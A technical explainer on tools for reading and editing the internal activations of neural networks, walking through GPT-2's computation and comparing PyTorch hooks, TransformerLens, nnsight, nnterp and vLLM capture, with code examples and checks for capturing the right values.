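# Tools for Inspecting the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks During Development

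## What can be read inside a trained network

A neural network is a computer program that works mostly with numbers set by a training process, instead of rules written by a programmer. It turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Each step produces intermediate numbers. Users of a finished product normally never see these, but the people who build the network can record them, search them for patterns and overwrite them while the program runs, using software called inspection tools. Developers use these tools to find out what a network has learned, why it went wrong on some input, or what a further round of training changed. The wider research effort is called interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the attempt to understand what models learn and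 why they behave as they do, instead of only watching what they output.

Most current tools are built for language models, and most large language models are transformers. This design, introduced in 2017, predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by today's standards but has the same basic parts as its successors. Partly for that reason, Cho, Kim and colleagues chose GPT-2 for the teaching tool in *Transformer Explainer* (2026).

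### One prompt through GPT-2 small

The programming tutorial *Building GPT-2 From Scratch* runs the model on the prompt "I live in France, and I speak". The model predicts "French" as the most likely next word, and the tutorial prints the shape of every array of numbers computed to make that prediction.

The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. This prompt has eight tokens, counting the comma, and the library adds a start marker at the front, so the model processes nine positions. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 entries. In Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model*, a notebook that runs the same model, the comma is number 11 and the word "is", with the space before it, is number 318.

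The model uses that number only to look up a row in a table. The row's 768 values are the token's embedding. The next step, attention, does not account for word order by itself, so the model adds a second row of 768 values that depends on the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector of 768 numbers per token that every later layer reads from and adds to.

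Twelve layers with the same structure follow. Each has an attention part and then a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Before each part, the model rescales a copy of the stream to keep the input values at a steady size.

Attention moves information between tokens. GPT-2 small has twelve attention heads per layer, and each head computes three vectors of 64 numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. The head scores how much token *i* should take from token *j* by taking the dot product of *i*'s query and *j*'s key and dividing it by 8, the square root of 64. It blocks all tokens later than *i*, then converts the remaining scores into positive weights that sum to one. It averages the value vectors using those weights, and a final matrix turns the average back into 768 numbers, which the model adds to the stream at *i*. Everything else in the network treats each position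 on its own. So if the stream at "speak" favours "French" because of the word "France", at least one head must have carried information forward from "France".

The MLP then works on each token separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, passes each of these through a function that leaves large positive values nearly unchanged and pushes strongly negative ones to about zero, and shrinks the result back to 768. People usually call the 3,072 intermediate values the transformer's neurons. The model again adds the result to the stream.

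Because every part only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets this out and describes the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer writes stays there for later layers unless one of them cancels it. This makes inspection easier, because subtracting the stream before a layer from the stream after it gives exactly what that layer contributed. The stream's value for one token after a given layer is called a hidden state. For GPT-2 small, the usual software returns thirteen hidden states per token, one for the embedding and one for each layer.

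After the last layer, the model rescales the stream once more and multiplies it by a matrix, which gives each of the 50,257 vocabulary entries a score at each of the nine positions. At "speak", " French" scores highest. To write a longer text, the software appends the chosen token and runs the model again.

| Step | What the numbers are | Shape for nine positions |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | One vocabulary number per position | 9 |
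| Embedding | Token row plus position row | 9 × 768 |
| Queries, keys, values | Three vectors per head and token | 9 × 12 × 64 each |
| Attention pattern | Weight of each token on each other token, per head | 12 × 9 × 9 |
| Head results | Averaged value vectors | 9 × 12 × 64 |
| Attention output | What the heads add to the stream | 9 × 768 |
| MLP neurons | The expanded middle layer | 9 × 3,072 |
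| MLP output | What the MLP adds to the stream | 9 × 768 |
| Residual stream after a layer | The running sum | 9 × 768 |
| Output scores | One score per vocabulary entry | 9 × 50,257 |

The printed shapes start with an extra 1, which is the number of texts in the batch. Without the output scores, the tutorial's list has 208 named arrays, with about 1.6 million numbers in total for a seven-word sentence. Some of the arrays are copies, since the stream leaving one layer is the stream entering the next, but that is still a lot to inspect for one short prompt and a very small model.

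### Weights and activations

The embedding table and the matrices inside the heads and MLPs are weights, which are set by training and stay the same for every input until someone trains the model further. GPT-2 small has 124,439,808 weights, nearly a third of them in the token embedding table. The numbers in the table above, from the embedding row down, are activations, which the model computes afresh for each input. Longer texts produce more of them. When TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, which documents a widely used inspection library, runs the same weights on a text of 33 tokens, the attention pattern in a layer measures 12 × 33 × 33 instead of 12 × 9 × 9.

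A developer can study a network's weights without running it, because they are stored in a file. The Calvin University notebook subtracts the embedding of "big" from that of "biggest" and adds that of "small". The best match for the result in the whole table is "smallest". We learn something about the vocabulary from this hand-picked example, but nothing about what happened on the France prompt. Studying that requires the activations, which exist only during a run and which the software mostly discards as soon as the next step has used them.

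### Numbers without labels

Suppose a developer has recorded the hidden state at "speak" after layer 8. It is a list of 768 numbers, and no documentation explains what the 431st means, because nobody assigned it a meaning. Training adjusted the weights to improve the model's predictions. As Barez and colleagues put it, people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

The individual numbers in the residual stream may not be the right things to examine. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the stream's 768-dimensional space, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged, even though every coordinate would have different values (they deal with the rescaling step separately). Any meaningful pattern in the stream is therefore more likely to be a direction, which is a particular mixture of all 768 numbers, than a single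 number.

Neurons in the MLP look more promising as units to interpret, because the activation function acts on each one individually. Some respond to one recognisable thing, but others, called polysemantic neurons, appear to respond to several unrelated things. A well-known example in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Researchers use the term "features" for patterns in the activations that correspond to something recognisable. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples. Anthropic (2025) defines features more strictly, as "interpretable building blocks that the model uses in its computations". A recognisable pattern can fall outside this definition, because the model may not use it.

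How many features can a layer hold? The obvious guess is one per neuron, or one per dimension. The superposition hypothesis is that networks hold more. In the simplest version, the activation vector *h* is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Here the *w*'s are fixed directions and the *f*'s change with the input. A space of 768 dimensions can have at most 768 directions at right angles to one another. With more features than that, some directions must overlap, so reading one feature also picks up a bit of the others, which is called interference.

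Features that share storage can still be read separately if they are rare. Suppose two features share a single number, *h*, which the first pushes up and the second pushes down, so that h = f₁ − f₂. The estimate of f₁ is *h* when *h* is positive and zero otherwise, and the estimate of f₂ is found the same way from −*h*. If f₁ is 0.8 and f₂ is zero, both estimates are right. If f₂ is instead 0.5, *h* is 0.3 and both estimates are wrong. But if each feature occurs independently on one input in a hundred, they occur together on only one in ten thousand. How much can be recovered also depends on the decoding method. Shi and colleagues report that as the features get rarer, this method recovers nearly all of the variation in both, whereas a purely linear one, which multiplies *h* by a constant and adds another, never recovers more than half.

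Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues note that features at right angles, which do not overlap, will also produce polysemantic neurons if their directions do not line up with the neurons. Superposition in real language models remains a hypothesis. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which extracts features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet on that assumption, calls it "a pragmatically useful theory" that has had little testing. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the classic evidence for superposition was misread and that most neurons are understandable as they stand.

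### Seeing outputs, reading activations, changing them

A person who can only type prompts and see replies learns that the model continues the France sentence with "French". With read access, meaning permission to see activations, they can also check whether the activations at "speak" contain information about France, and from which layer on. With write access, meaning permission to change activations during the run, they can remove that information, let the model finish, and see whether the answer changes.

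In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) show how writing to a model's activations can change its output. They run Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on "The truth is the" and set three neurons in one MLP to 10 at the last token. The model continues with "lie" instead of "truth". The edit leaves the weights untouched, so the next run without it behaves as before. Fine-tuning, or further training, is a separate capability that changes the weights themselves and has longer-lasting effects. The researchers note that commercial services generally offer neither activations nor gradients (the quantities training uses to decide how to adjust each weight).

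Policy writing on AI describes access to a model in terms borrowed from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send queries and see outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, which may be some activations or just the probabilities of output tokens. White-box access is full access to the weights, activations and gradients, with the ability to fine-tune. The paper also describes an intermediate arrangement in which an outsider can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its weights. None of these labels distinguishes reading a model's internals from changing them, and not everyone uses the labels the same way. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box means having the logs, prompts and tool records of a deployed system, without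 access to the model's internals. A company's report that it gave someone "grey-box access" therefore doesn't establish what that person could see.

### When developers look

Developers can inspect a model long before it is finished. Training software saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals, and a developer who has kept them can load each one and run the same inputs through it. Barez and colleagues review work in which researchers do this to follow features as they form and drift, and to look for internal signs that come before a sudden change in ability.

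Developers can also inspect a network after fine-tuning, comparing it with the earlier version to see what the extra training changed inside. Researchers call this comparison model diffing.

A company may also bring in outside evaluators before release, but they get much less access than its own staff. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that these evaluators often see only the model's outputs, sometimes with its written reasoning, and have days rather than weeks to work. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, outside evaluators should get "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose three levels of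 access, with activations and gradients fully available only at the highest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also describes current outside access to internals as "highly limited".

Once a model is in service, its operator can monitor activations on live traffic or investigate after something has gone wrong. What an investigator can examine depends on their access to the model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* describes the typical cases: the model's owner can examine the weights and checkpoints, a business that rents the model has its own logs, and a regulator has only the inputs, outputs and visible behaviour unless the owner cooperates.

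### Where the tools came from

The first modern viewers were for image models. According to Barez and colleagues, Zeiler and Fergus in 2014 visualised the filters of AlexNet, an image classifier, and saw edges in the early layers and more complex patterns in later ones. Others soon examined text networks by hand and found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. From 2017 the online journal *Distill* published a series of studies that visualised features in image models. Language models then became too large for the existing methods. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *Garcon* that a notebook with hooks, small functions attached to parts of a model, worked well until the model no longer fitted on one machine. Anthropic therefore built Garçon, an internal tool of about a thousand lines that kept the model on a server, loaded any saved snapshot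 from its file path, and exposed named points where a researcher could read or replace an array. Neel Nanda, one of its users, later left the company and found few similar tools in public. He wrote in the TransformerLens demo notebook that he was "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". Nanda (2022) released his own library, *TransformerLens*, which took its core features from Garçon and could load more than forty open models. The library was originally called EasyTransformer, and it produced the France printout under that name.

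## Getting activations out of a running model

A developer has to save an activation before the software discards it, which usually means adding code that runs at the right moment. Some values need only a single option. Hugging Face, which hosts a large share of open models, maintains Transformers, a Python library that many people use to run them. The library has an option to return every layer's hidden states along with the output. Reading the neurons of one MLP or changing any activation takes more work.

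Developers can get activations out of a running model in four ways, all of which rely on hooks. The most direct is to attach the hooks by hand. TransformerLens, up to version 2, re-implemented each model with access points built in. nnsight, the library from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, runs a short piece of the developer's code in step with the original model. TransformerLens 3 and a smaller library called nnterp also keep the original model, but give its parts uniform names.

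### PyTorch hooks

Most open models run on PyTorch, a programming library that represents a network as a tree of modules. A module is a piece of the network with a function that computes its output from its input, and it usually has its own weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, the path `layers[16].mlp.down_proj` leads to the seventeenth layer (counting starts at zero), then to that layer's MLP, then to the matrix that takes the activations of the MLP's 14,336 neurons as input.

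A hook is a function that PyTorch calls every time a chosen module runs. A forward pre-hook runs just before the module, receives only its input, and can replace that input. A forward hook runs just after the module, receives both its input and output, and can replace the output.

The edit that made Llama continue "The truth is the" with "lie" needs only a pre-hook. This version is adapted from the code that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give, and it assumes that the developer has already loaded the model and split the prompt into tokens:

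```python
neurons = [394, 5490, 8929]

def set_neurons(module, args):
    args[0][:, -1, neurons] = 10

target = model.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj
handle = target.register_forward_pre_hook(set_neurons)
result = model(**tokens)
handle.remove()

best = result.logits[0, -1].argmax()
print(tokenizer.decode(best))
```

The first line lists the three neurons by number. The next two lines define the hook function, which changes nothing until PyTorch calls it. `args` holds the module's inputs, and the first input, `args[0]`, is an array whose three axes are text in the batch, token, and neuron. In the index, `:` selects every text, `-1` selects the last token, and `neurons` selects the three neurons. The function sets the selected values to 10.

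The line that starts with `target` finds the module. `register_forward_pre_hook` attaches `set_neurons` to it and returns a handle. `model(**tokens)` then runs the whole network. When the run reaches the MLP in layer 16, PyTorch calls `set_neurons`, `down_proj` multiplies the edited values, and every later layer works from the changed stream. `handle.remove()` detaches the hook. Without this line, the edit would apply to every later run, and it is easy to forget in a notebook where the model stays loaded. The last two lines take the highest-scoring vocabulary entry at the last position and convert it to text.

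A developer can read a value without changing it by writing a forward hook that stores a copy of the output. Hooks work on any PyTorch network, including image models and networks written from scratch, and require no extra library. They are often enough for one or two access points.

Hooks become awkward as experiments grow. Each access point needs its own function, or a shared function that tracks which point it is handling. Module paths differ between models, so code written for Llama fails on GPT-2. Hooks also reach only the inputs and outputs of modules. A model computes its attention weights (how much each token takes from each other token) partway through the attention module's function, so a hook can capture them only if the module returns them.

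### Re-implementing the model

TransformerLens 1 and 2 avoided these problems by copying each supported model's weights into the library's own general transformer, HookedTransformer, instead of running the model's original code. HookedTransformer had a hook point wherever a researcher might want to look. A hook point is a small module that returns its input unchanged and exists only so that a hook can attach to it. The hook points had the same names whichever model the user loaded. For example, the residual stream entering the first layer was `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre`, and the first layer's attention weights were `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern`. Calling `run_with_cache` on a prompt returned the output scores and a dictionary of all the activations under these names.

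An experiment written for GPT-2 could therefore run on another supported model with few changes, and attention weights were as easy to get as any other activation.

By default, HookedTransformer also altered the weights as it loaded them. After rescaling its copy of the stream, GPT-2 multiplies every number by a learned scale γ and adds a learned offset β. If *x* is the rescaled copy and *W* the next weight matrix, the result is

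W(γx + β) = (Wγ)x + Wβ

with γ applied to each number separately. TransformerLens stored Wγ as the new matrix and Wβ as a constant, so that the scale and offset disappeared as a separate step. It also removed the average from whatever the layers write to the stream. This has no effect on GPT-2's predictions, because the rescaling step subtracts the average anyway. Finally, it shifted all the output scores at a position by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities as they were. These changes make it simpler to trace a prediction back to the parts that contributed to it. But the activations are no longer the ones that the original model computes, even though the predictions match.

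The approach failed because it was too hard to maintain. Larson (2026) became the main maintainer in February 2026. In the 17 April release announcement, *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson calls adding new models the biggest pain point of versions 1 and 2. Someone had to fit every new architecture into the shared implementation by hand, and any difference from the Hugging Face version could become a bug. Larson describes the single implementation as "a beautiful design in theory" but says that support for new models lagged behind the field and requests for specific ones piled up.

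### Tracing code against the original model

nnsight leaves the model's code in place. In nnsight, the truth edit looks like this:

```python
with model.trace("The truth is the"):
    model.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10
    result = model.output.save()
```

The first line opens a block and supplies the prompt, which nnsight splits into tokens. The second replaces the code that defined, registered and removed the hook. It sets the same three neurons to 10 at the last token of the input to `down_proj`. The third saves the model's output, since nnsight discards values from inside the block unless the developer saves them. After the block, the developer picks the highest-scoring token from `result`, as in the hook version. Adding `remote=True` to the first line sends the same experiment to a shared server that already holds the model.

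The code inside the block is written as if the values already exist, but the model has not run when Python first reaches that code. nnsight has handled this in two ways.

#### The intervention graph

In the version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, the block did not compute anything. It built a plan, which they call an intervention graph.

Their definition starts from the model's own computation graph. This has one kind of node for values and another for operations, with arrows from each value to the operations that use it and from each operation to the value it produces. In nnsight, the operations are PyTorch modules. The developer's code builds a second, much smaller graph of the same kind, and two sorts of arrows join it to the first:

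- A getter (v, a′) carries a value *v* from the model to an operation a′ in the developer's graph.
- A setter (v′, a) carries a value v′ from the developer's graph back to an operation *a* in the model.

In the truth example, one part of the developer's graph takes the input of `down_proj`, sets three entries to 10 and returns the result to the model. A separate part saves the model's output.

The combined graph must contain no cycles. For every getter and setter in a piece, there must be no path of arrows from *a* to *v* or from *v′* to *a′*. For example, a developer cannot take the output of layer 20, modify it and write it into layer 5 during the same run. Layer 20's output depends on layer 5, so there is a path from the place where the setter writes to the value that the getter reads. Copying from layer 5 to layer 20 is fine. To copy backwards, the developer has to run the model twice,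 saving the value in the first run and writing it in the second.

The definition gives each connected piece its own getters and setters. The truth example can therefore change layer 16 and read the resulting final output, because nothing computed from that output goes back into the model.

When the block ended, nnsight attached hooks to every module named in the code and started the model. Each time a hook fired, nnsight carried out that module's part of the plan, and after the run it removed the hooks. It freed each intermediate value once no remaining operation needed it. `.save()` prevented this by adding an operation that never finished using the value.

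Because the graph was data and not a running program, a developer could store it in a file or send it to another machine. However, every value inside the block was a placeholder. nnsight had to intercept 217 basic PyTorch operations to record what the developer did with these placeholders, and printing one showed a description of a planned step instead of numbers. An optional trial run with dummy arrays could catch errors in array shapes before the real run.

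#### Code that waits for the model

By version 0.6, nnsight had stopped building a graph. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), the project behind the library, describes a more direct method in the package's documentation, *nnsight*. The library captures the block's source code, skips over the block, and runs the code in a separate thread, which can pause and resume independently of the main program. When the developer's code reaches an expression such as `.output`, its thread pauses. The model runs until it has computed that value, a PyTorch hook passes the value to the waiting thread, and the developer's code continues. If the code assigns a new value, the model continues with that value.

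The developer now has the real array inside the block and can use ordinary Python on it. But the code has to access modules in the order the model runs them. If it requests the output of layer 5 and then the output of layer 2, the thread waits while the model computes layers 0 to 5, then receives layer 5's output. By then layer 2 has already run and will not run again, so nnsight stops with an `OutOfOrderError`.

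The same rule holds within a layer, where attention comes before the MLP and both come before the layer's output. It also affects gradients, which PyTorch computes by working backwards from the output. The developer must first get the activation, then the output, and only then start the backward pass, as examples in nnterp's *NNsight Best Practices* show. It is too late to ask for the activation during the backward pass, even though its gradient becomes available then.

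A related problem occurs in text generation when a loop has no fixed end. The loop waits for another token after the model has produced its last one, so any code after it in the same block never runs. Giving the loop a fixed number of steps avoids this.

Several prompts can share one run. Each gets its own sub-block and thread, and nnsight runs the threads one after another, so a later thread can use a value from an earlier one. In NDIF's example, the first prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the second is a row of underscores. The code copies the first prompt's embeddings over the second's.

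When a developer only wants to read activations, `tracer.cache()` can record many modules without a separate line for each, and `tracer.stop()` can end the run once the code has collected the required activations. According to nnterp's guide, stopping early often makes a run two to five times faster, though the speedup depends on how deep the last layer of interest is.

nnsight can also look inside a module. Its `.source` feature rewrites the module's function so that each operation in it gets a name and becomes an access point. For GPT-2's attention module, one of these names is `attention_interface_0`. This is how nnsight reaches values that an ordinary hook cannot, but the names come from the text of the model's code, so they can change whenever someone edits that code.

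The package page for version 0.8.4 of NDIF's *nnsight*, published in November 2026, still tells users to write their changes in the order they happen.

### Uniform names over the original model

Working with the original code means using its module names and output formats, which vary from model to model. GPT-2's layers are under `transformer.h`, and Llama's are under `model.layers`. Some modules return a single array, while others return a tuple (a fixed list) whose first entry is the array.

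This second difference is more dangerous because it can change between releases without causing an error. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) reports that the layers of Qwen and Llama models switched from returning tuples to returning plain arrays in version 4.54 of Transformers, which led to silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. For example, if a layer returns a tuple, the line `layer.output[0][:] = 0` sets every text's activations to zero, because `output[0]` is the array for the whole batch. If the layer returns a plain array, `output[0]` is the first text in the batch, so the line zeroes only that text's activations. GPT-2 has changed in the same way. Its layers return tuples in the documentation for nnsight 0.6.2 and plain arrays in the documentation for 0.8.4.

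Such changes may now reach users sooner. Hugging Face announced in its release notes for Transformers 5.0, *pypi transformers 5.0.0* (January 2026), that minor releases would come weekly instead of every five weeks. Developers can help keep an experiment working by recording the exact version they used and staying on it.

#### nnterp

nnterp is a thin layer over nnsight that Dumas wrote to hide these differences. When it loads a model, it renames the modules to one scheme. The token embedding becomes `embed_tokens`, the layers become `layers`, the attention part and the MLP inside each layer become `self_attn` and `mlp`, the last rescaling step becomes `ln_final`, and the output matrix becomes `lm_head`. For GPT-2 this means renaming `transformer.h` to `layers`, `attn` to `self_attn` and `transformer.ln_f` to `ln_final`. Llama needs less, mainly moving `model.layers` to `layers`. A developer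 with an unusual model can supply the list of names, and the original names keep working alongside the new ones.

nnterp also has accessors such as `layers_output[5]` and `mlps_input[5]`. These always read or write the array itself, whether or not the module wraps it in a tuple, so they remove the problem with `output[0]`. The library runs a few checks on each model as it loads. Everything else is nnsight, including the rule about order.

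Dumas reports coverage of more than 50 model variants, but counts 16 architecture families in one place and 21 in another. The paper's appendix lists 26 model classes that passed its tests, though support for attention weights is still unfinished for four of them.

#### TransformerBridge

TransformerLens 3 replaces HookedTransformer with TransformerBridge, which loads and wraps the Hugging Face model. For each architecture, an adapter records where the embedding, attention, MLP, rescaling steps and layers are in the original code, and attaches hook points with standard names to them. According to Larson, this requires one adapter per architecture instead of one implementation per model.

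Version 2.0 of Nanda's library supported roughly two dozen model families. Version 3.0 was released with support for 48 architectures and 9,000 models, and the current project page gives a figure of more than 50 architecture families. The model count is much larger because a single adapter covers every model with the same design, including the many fine-tuned copies that people upload. Not all 9,000 models have necessarily been checked, and the project keeps a separate list of those it has verified from end to end.

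The list also includes models other than ordinary transformers, such as LLaVA, which takes images as well as text. There is early support for Mamba, which carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention. Mamba-2 has no attention weights to read, but TransformerLens can compute an equivalent table to compare with a transformer's attention weights. Larson describes the Mamba adapters as rough proofs of concept.

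The change looks small for most users, since `run_with_cache`, `run_with_hooks` and `generate` work as before. The preferred name for the stream entering the first layer is now `blocks.0.hook_in`, but `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` works throughout version 3.

The most important change is that TransformerBridge leaves the weights as Hugging Face supplies them, so its activations follow the original model's and differ from those that version 2 produced by default. A probe, which is a small classifier that predicts some property from activations, could therefore give wrong answers without any error if it was trained on version 2's activations and then run on TransformerBridge's defaults. According to TransformerLens' migration guide, calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading applies the old processing again.

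The new loading function dropped the option to spread a model over several graphics processors (GPUs), and in April the maintainers were still working out a replacement. HookedTransformer remains available for now, but according to TransformerLens' *Model Tables* page, the next major version will remove it. Larson is also building a tool that uses Anthropic's Claude to draft new adapters, with the aim of perhaps automating that work entirely.

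#### Attention weights

Attention weights remain hard to capture with any tool that runs the original code. Fast implementations such as FlashAttention never store the full table of weights, which grows with the square of the text's length. They compute the result in small blocks instead, so a hook has no table to read. Loading the model with the slower "eager" implementation solves this, because it does build the table. TransformerBridge does this to support its hooks, according to TransformerLens' *supported_architectures package* reference. nnterp does it when the developer sets `enable_attention_probs=True`. It then finds the weights through nnsight's `.source`, and Dumas warns that a new Hugging Face release may break this by, for example, renaming a variable.

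Once the attention weights are available, the developer can also change them. An example in nnterp's *Advanced Features* sets the weight that every token gives to the first token to zero, then divides each row by its new sum so that it again adds up to one. Code based on this example should skip the first row, because in a model like GPT-2 the first token can attend only to itself. Its row would add up to zero, and dividing by zero would fill the later layers with invalid numbers.

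### Speed

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed four libraries on the same machine, which had four Nvidia H100 GPUs. Besides nnsight and TransformerLens, they included baukit, a small set of tools for reading and editing activations in local models. The fourth was pyvene, in which a developer describes the changes in a configuration and the library attaches the hooks. The researchers measured how long each library took to load a model, and how long it took to do activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run into another to see how the output changes. Each patching run used a batch of 32 sentences. The results are in seconds:

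| Library | Load GPT2-XL | Load Gemma-7B | Load Llama-3.1-8B | Patch GPT2-XL | Patch Gemma-7B | Patch Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 3.15 | 6.11 | 4.53 | 0.073 | 0.220 | 0.352 |
| pyvene | 3.14 | 6.26 | 5.74 | 0.074 | 0.222 | 0.348 |
| TransformerLens | 8.99 | 21.56 | 20.63 | 0.205 | 0.208 | 0.332 |
| nnsight | 3.53 | 6.35 | 5.99 | 0.073 | 0.227 | 0.335 |

TransformerLens took about three times as long to load a model, probably because it converted the weights to its own format. The researchers call the patching times comparable and advise choosing by features and ease of use. The times were close for the two larger models, where TransformerLens was slightly the fastest, but on GPT2-XL it took nearly three times as long as the others. The researchers don't explain this difference.

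These numbers date from January 2025, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues presented the paper at ICLR that year. At the time, TransformerLens still re-implemented models and nnsight still built graphs. Both libraries have since replaced the code that the test measured, so developers can't use the table to choose between the current versions. Even in 2025, the differences were little reason to prefer one library, because a developer loads a model once per session and a 15-second delay matters little over an afternoon of experiments.

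### Choosing a method

The choice of tool usually depends first on the type of model. For a network that isn't a language model, the options are plain hooks and nnsight. Neither works if the network runs on JAX, Google's alternative to PyTorch, but Penzai is a JAX library for displaying and altering a network's computation graph. For a common open language model on one GPU, TransformerBridge is a reasonable default, especially for recording many activations and looking through them afterwards. nnterp fits better when an experiment is complicated, for example because it passes values between prompts, and has to run on several model families. Its current documentation also includes an option for remote runs, which Dumas had listed as future work.

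All of these tools can modify activations as well as read them, so a developer who needs to modify them can use any option except requesting hidden states from Transformers.

| Method | Model type | Reading and writing | Attention weights | Tolerance for breakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state option in Transformers | Hugging Face models | Reading only | Separate option, with eager attention | Low tolerance is fine |
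| PyTorch hooks | Any PyTorch network | Both, with a function for each access point | Only if the module returns them | Some needed: paths and output formats can change |
| HookedTransformer (TransformerLens 1 and 2) | Transformers on a fixed list | Both, by hook name | Yes, with their own hook point | Low is fine for a finished project on a fixed version; unsuitable for new work |
| nnsight | Any PyTorch network | Both, in the order the model runs | Through `.source`, if the code computes them | High needed, above all for values inside modules |
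| TransformerBridge (TransformerLens 3) | More than 50 architecture families | Both, by hook name | Yes, with eager attention | Some needed: names hold through version 3, but support for several GPUs was unsettled in April 2026 |
| nnterp | About 20 architecture families | Both, in the order the model runs | For most supported models, if switched on at loading | Some needed for layers and MLPs, high for attention weights |

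## Checking that the captured numbers are the right ones

Code that captures the wrong activation often runs without an error. A transformer computes many arrays of the same shape, so a developer who records the wrong one still gets plausible numbers and can train a probe on them without noticing. To find the mistake, the developer has to compare the capture with something known, such as the expected shape, the model's output, or the same activation captured with other software.

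### Changed output formats

The switch from tuples to plain arrays in Transformers 4.54 changed the shape of what `layer.output[0]` returns without raising an error. For a batch of 8 texts of 20 tokens each, with 4,096 numbers per hidden state, the shape went from 8 × 20 × 4,096 to 20 × 4,096. If the next line takes entry 0 again to get the first text, it now gets only that text's first token.

The release notes would probably not have helped, because Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 4.54.0* lists six breaking changes and this is not one of them. Checking the array's exact shape does catch the problem, and Dumas reports that nnterp's automatic checks found it on the first day. The number of texts in the test batch should differ from the number of tokens per text, because otherwise those two axes could be swapped without changing the shape.

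The list of hidden states that Transformers can return is also easy to misread. Its first entry is the embedding, so `hidden_states[5]` is the output of the fifth layer, which the model's code numbers as layer 4. Hugging Face's *Model outputs* warns that the last entry may differ from `last_hidden_state`, because some models apply the final rescaling step to the last hidden state before returning it. The serving engine vLLM can also save the last layer's output, but vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* notes that it does so without the rescaling, so two correct captures can differ at the last layer.

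Hidden states can also be missing from the output. Newer versions of Transformers collect them with hooks on particular module classes. According to Hugging Face's *Tracing model intermediate outputs*, these hooks never fire if a developer builds a model by hand with a replacement class and doesn't update the list of classes to record. The developer can detect this by counting the hidden states, since there should be one more than the number of layers.

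### Additions that vLLM postpones

Suppose the residual stream is (3.0, 1.0) after a layer's attention part, and the MLP's output is (0.2, −0.1). The stream after the layer should be (3.2, 0.9). To save time, vLLM leaves this addition to the next layer, which combines it with the rescaling in one operation. In vLLM's published Llama code, a layer therefore returns a pair of arrays, first the MLP's output and then the stream without it. A hook that takes the first array, as hooks for other libraries often do, records (0.2, −0.1) instead of (3.2, 0.9).

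A shape check won't detect that a hook has captured only one of the two arrays a vLLM layer returns, because that array has the right shape. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, describes a library for running probes inside vLLM that adds the two arrays and stores the sum in a new one, because vLLM later overwrites both originals. For the same reason, a hook that keeps a reference to an original instead of a copy can end up with values from a later step. The library stops with an error if a layer returns a format it doesn't recognise.

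Khatri tests the capture by running the same small model in Transformers and in vLLM, with 32-bit numbers and the same prompt. The test compares the stream at the first and last layers, token by token, using the relative error:

relative error = length of (reference − captured) / length of reference

The test allows a relative error of at most 0.001. In the example above, the difference is (3.0, 1.0), with length 3.16, and the reference has length 3.32, so the error is 0.95. The test uses two tiny models with random weights, a Llama, where the addition is postponed, and a GPT-2, where it isn't. Random weights are enough because the test only checks which array the hook reads.

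vLLM can also replay a recorded sequence of GPU operations, known as a CUDA graph, which bypasses Python hooks altogether. Counting how often each hook runs will show this.

vLLM has had its own way of extracting hidden states since version 0.18.0. In *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, Schmitt-Ulms gives small mismatches between Transformers and vLLM as one reason for building it. The mismatches mattered because people had been using Transformers to generate training data for models that would later read vLLM's hidden states.

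### Weight folding and centering

By default, TransformerLens 2 folded GPT-2's learned scale γ and offset β into the next matrix *W*, which kept the predictions the same but changed the activations. The matrix step may also add a constant *b*. With *x* for the rescaled copy of the stream, ⊙ for multiplication number by number, and diag γ for the matrix with γ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

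W(γ ⊙ x + β) + b = (W diag γ)x + (Wβ + b)

The folded model stores W diag γ as its matrix and Wβ + b as its constant. Take x = (1, −1), γ = (2, 0.5), β = (0, 1), W = (1, 3) and b = 0:

| | Original weights | Folded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Vector that enters the matrix | (2 × 1 + 0, 0.5 × −1 + 1) = (2, 0.5) | (1, −1) |
| Matrix | (1, 3) | (1 × 2, 3 × 0.5) = (2, 1.5) |
| Constant | 0 | 1 × 0 + 3 × 1 = 3 |
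| Output | 2 + 1.5 + 0 = 3.5 | 2 − 1.5 + 3 = 3.5 |

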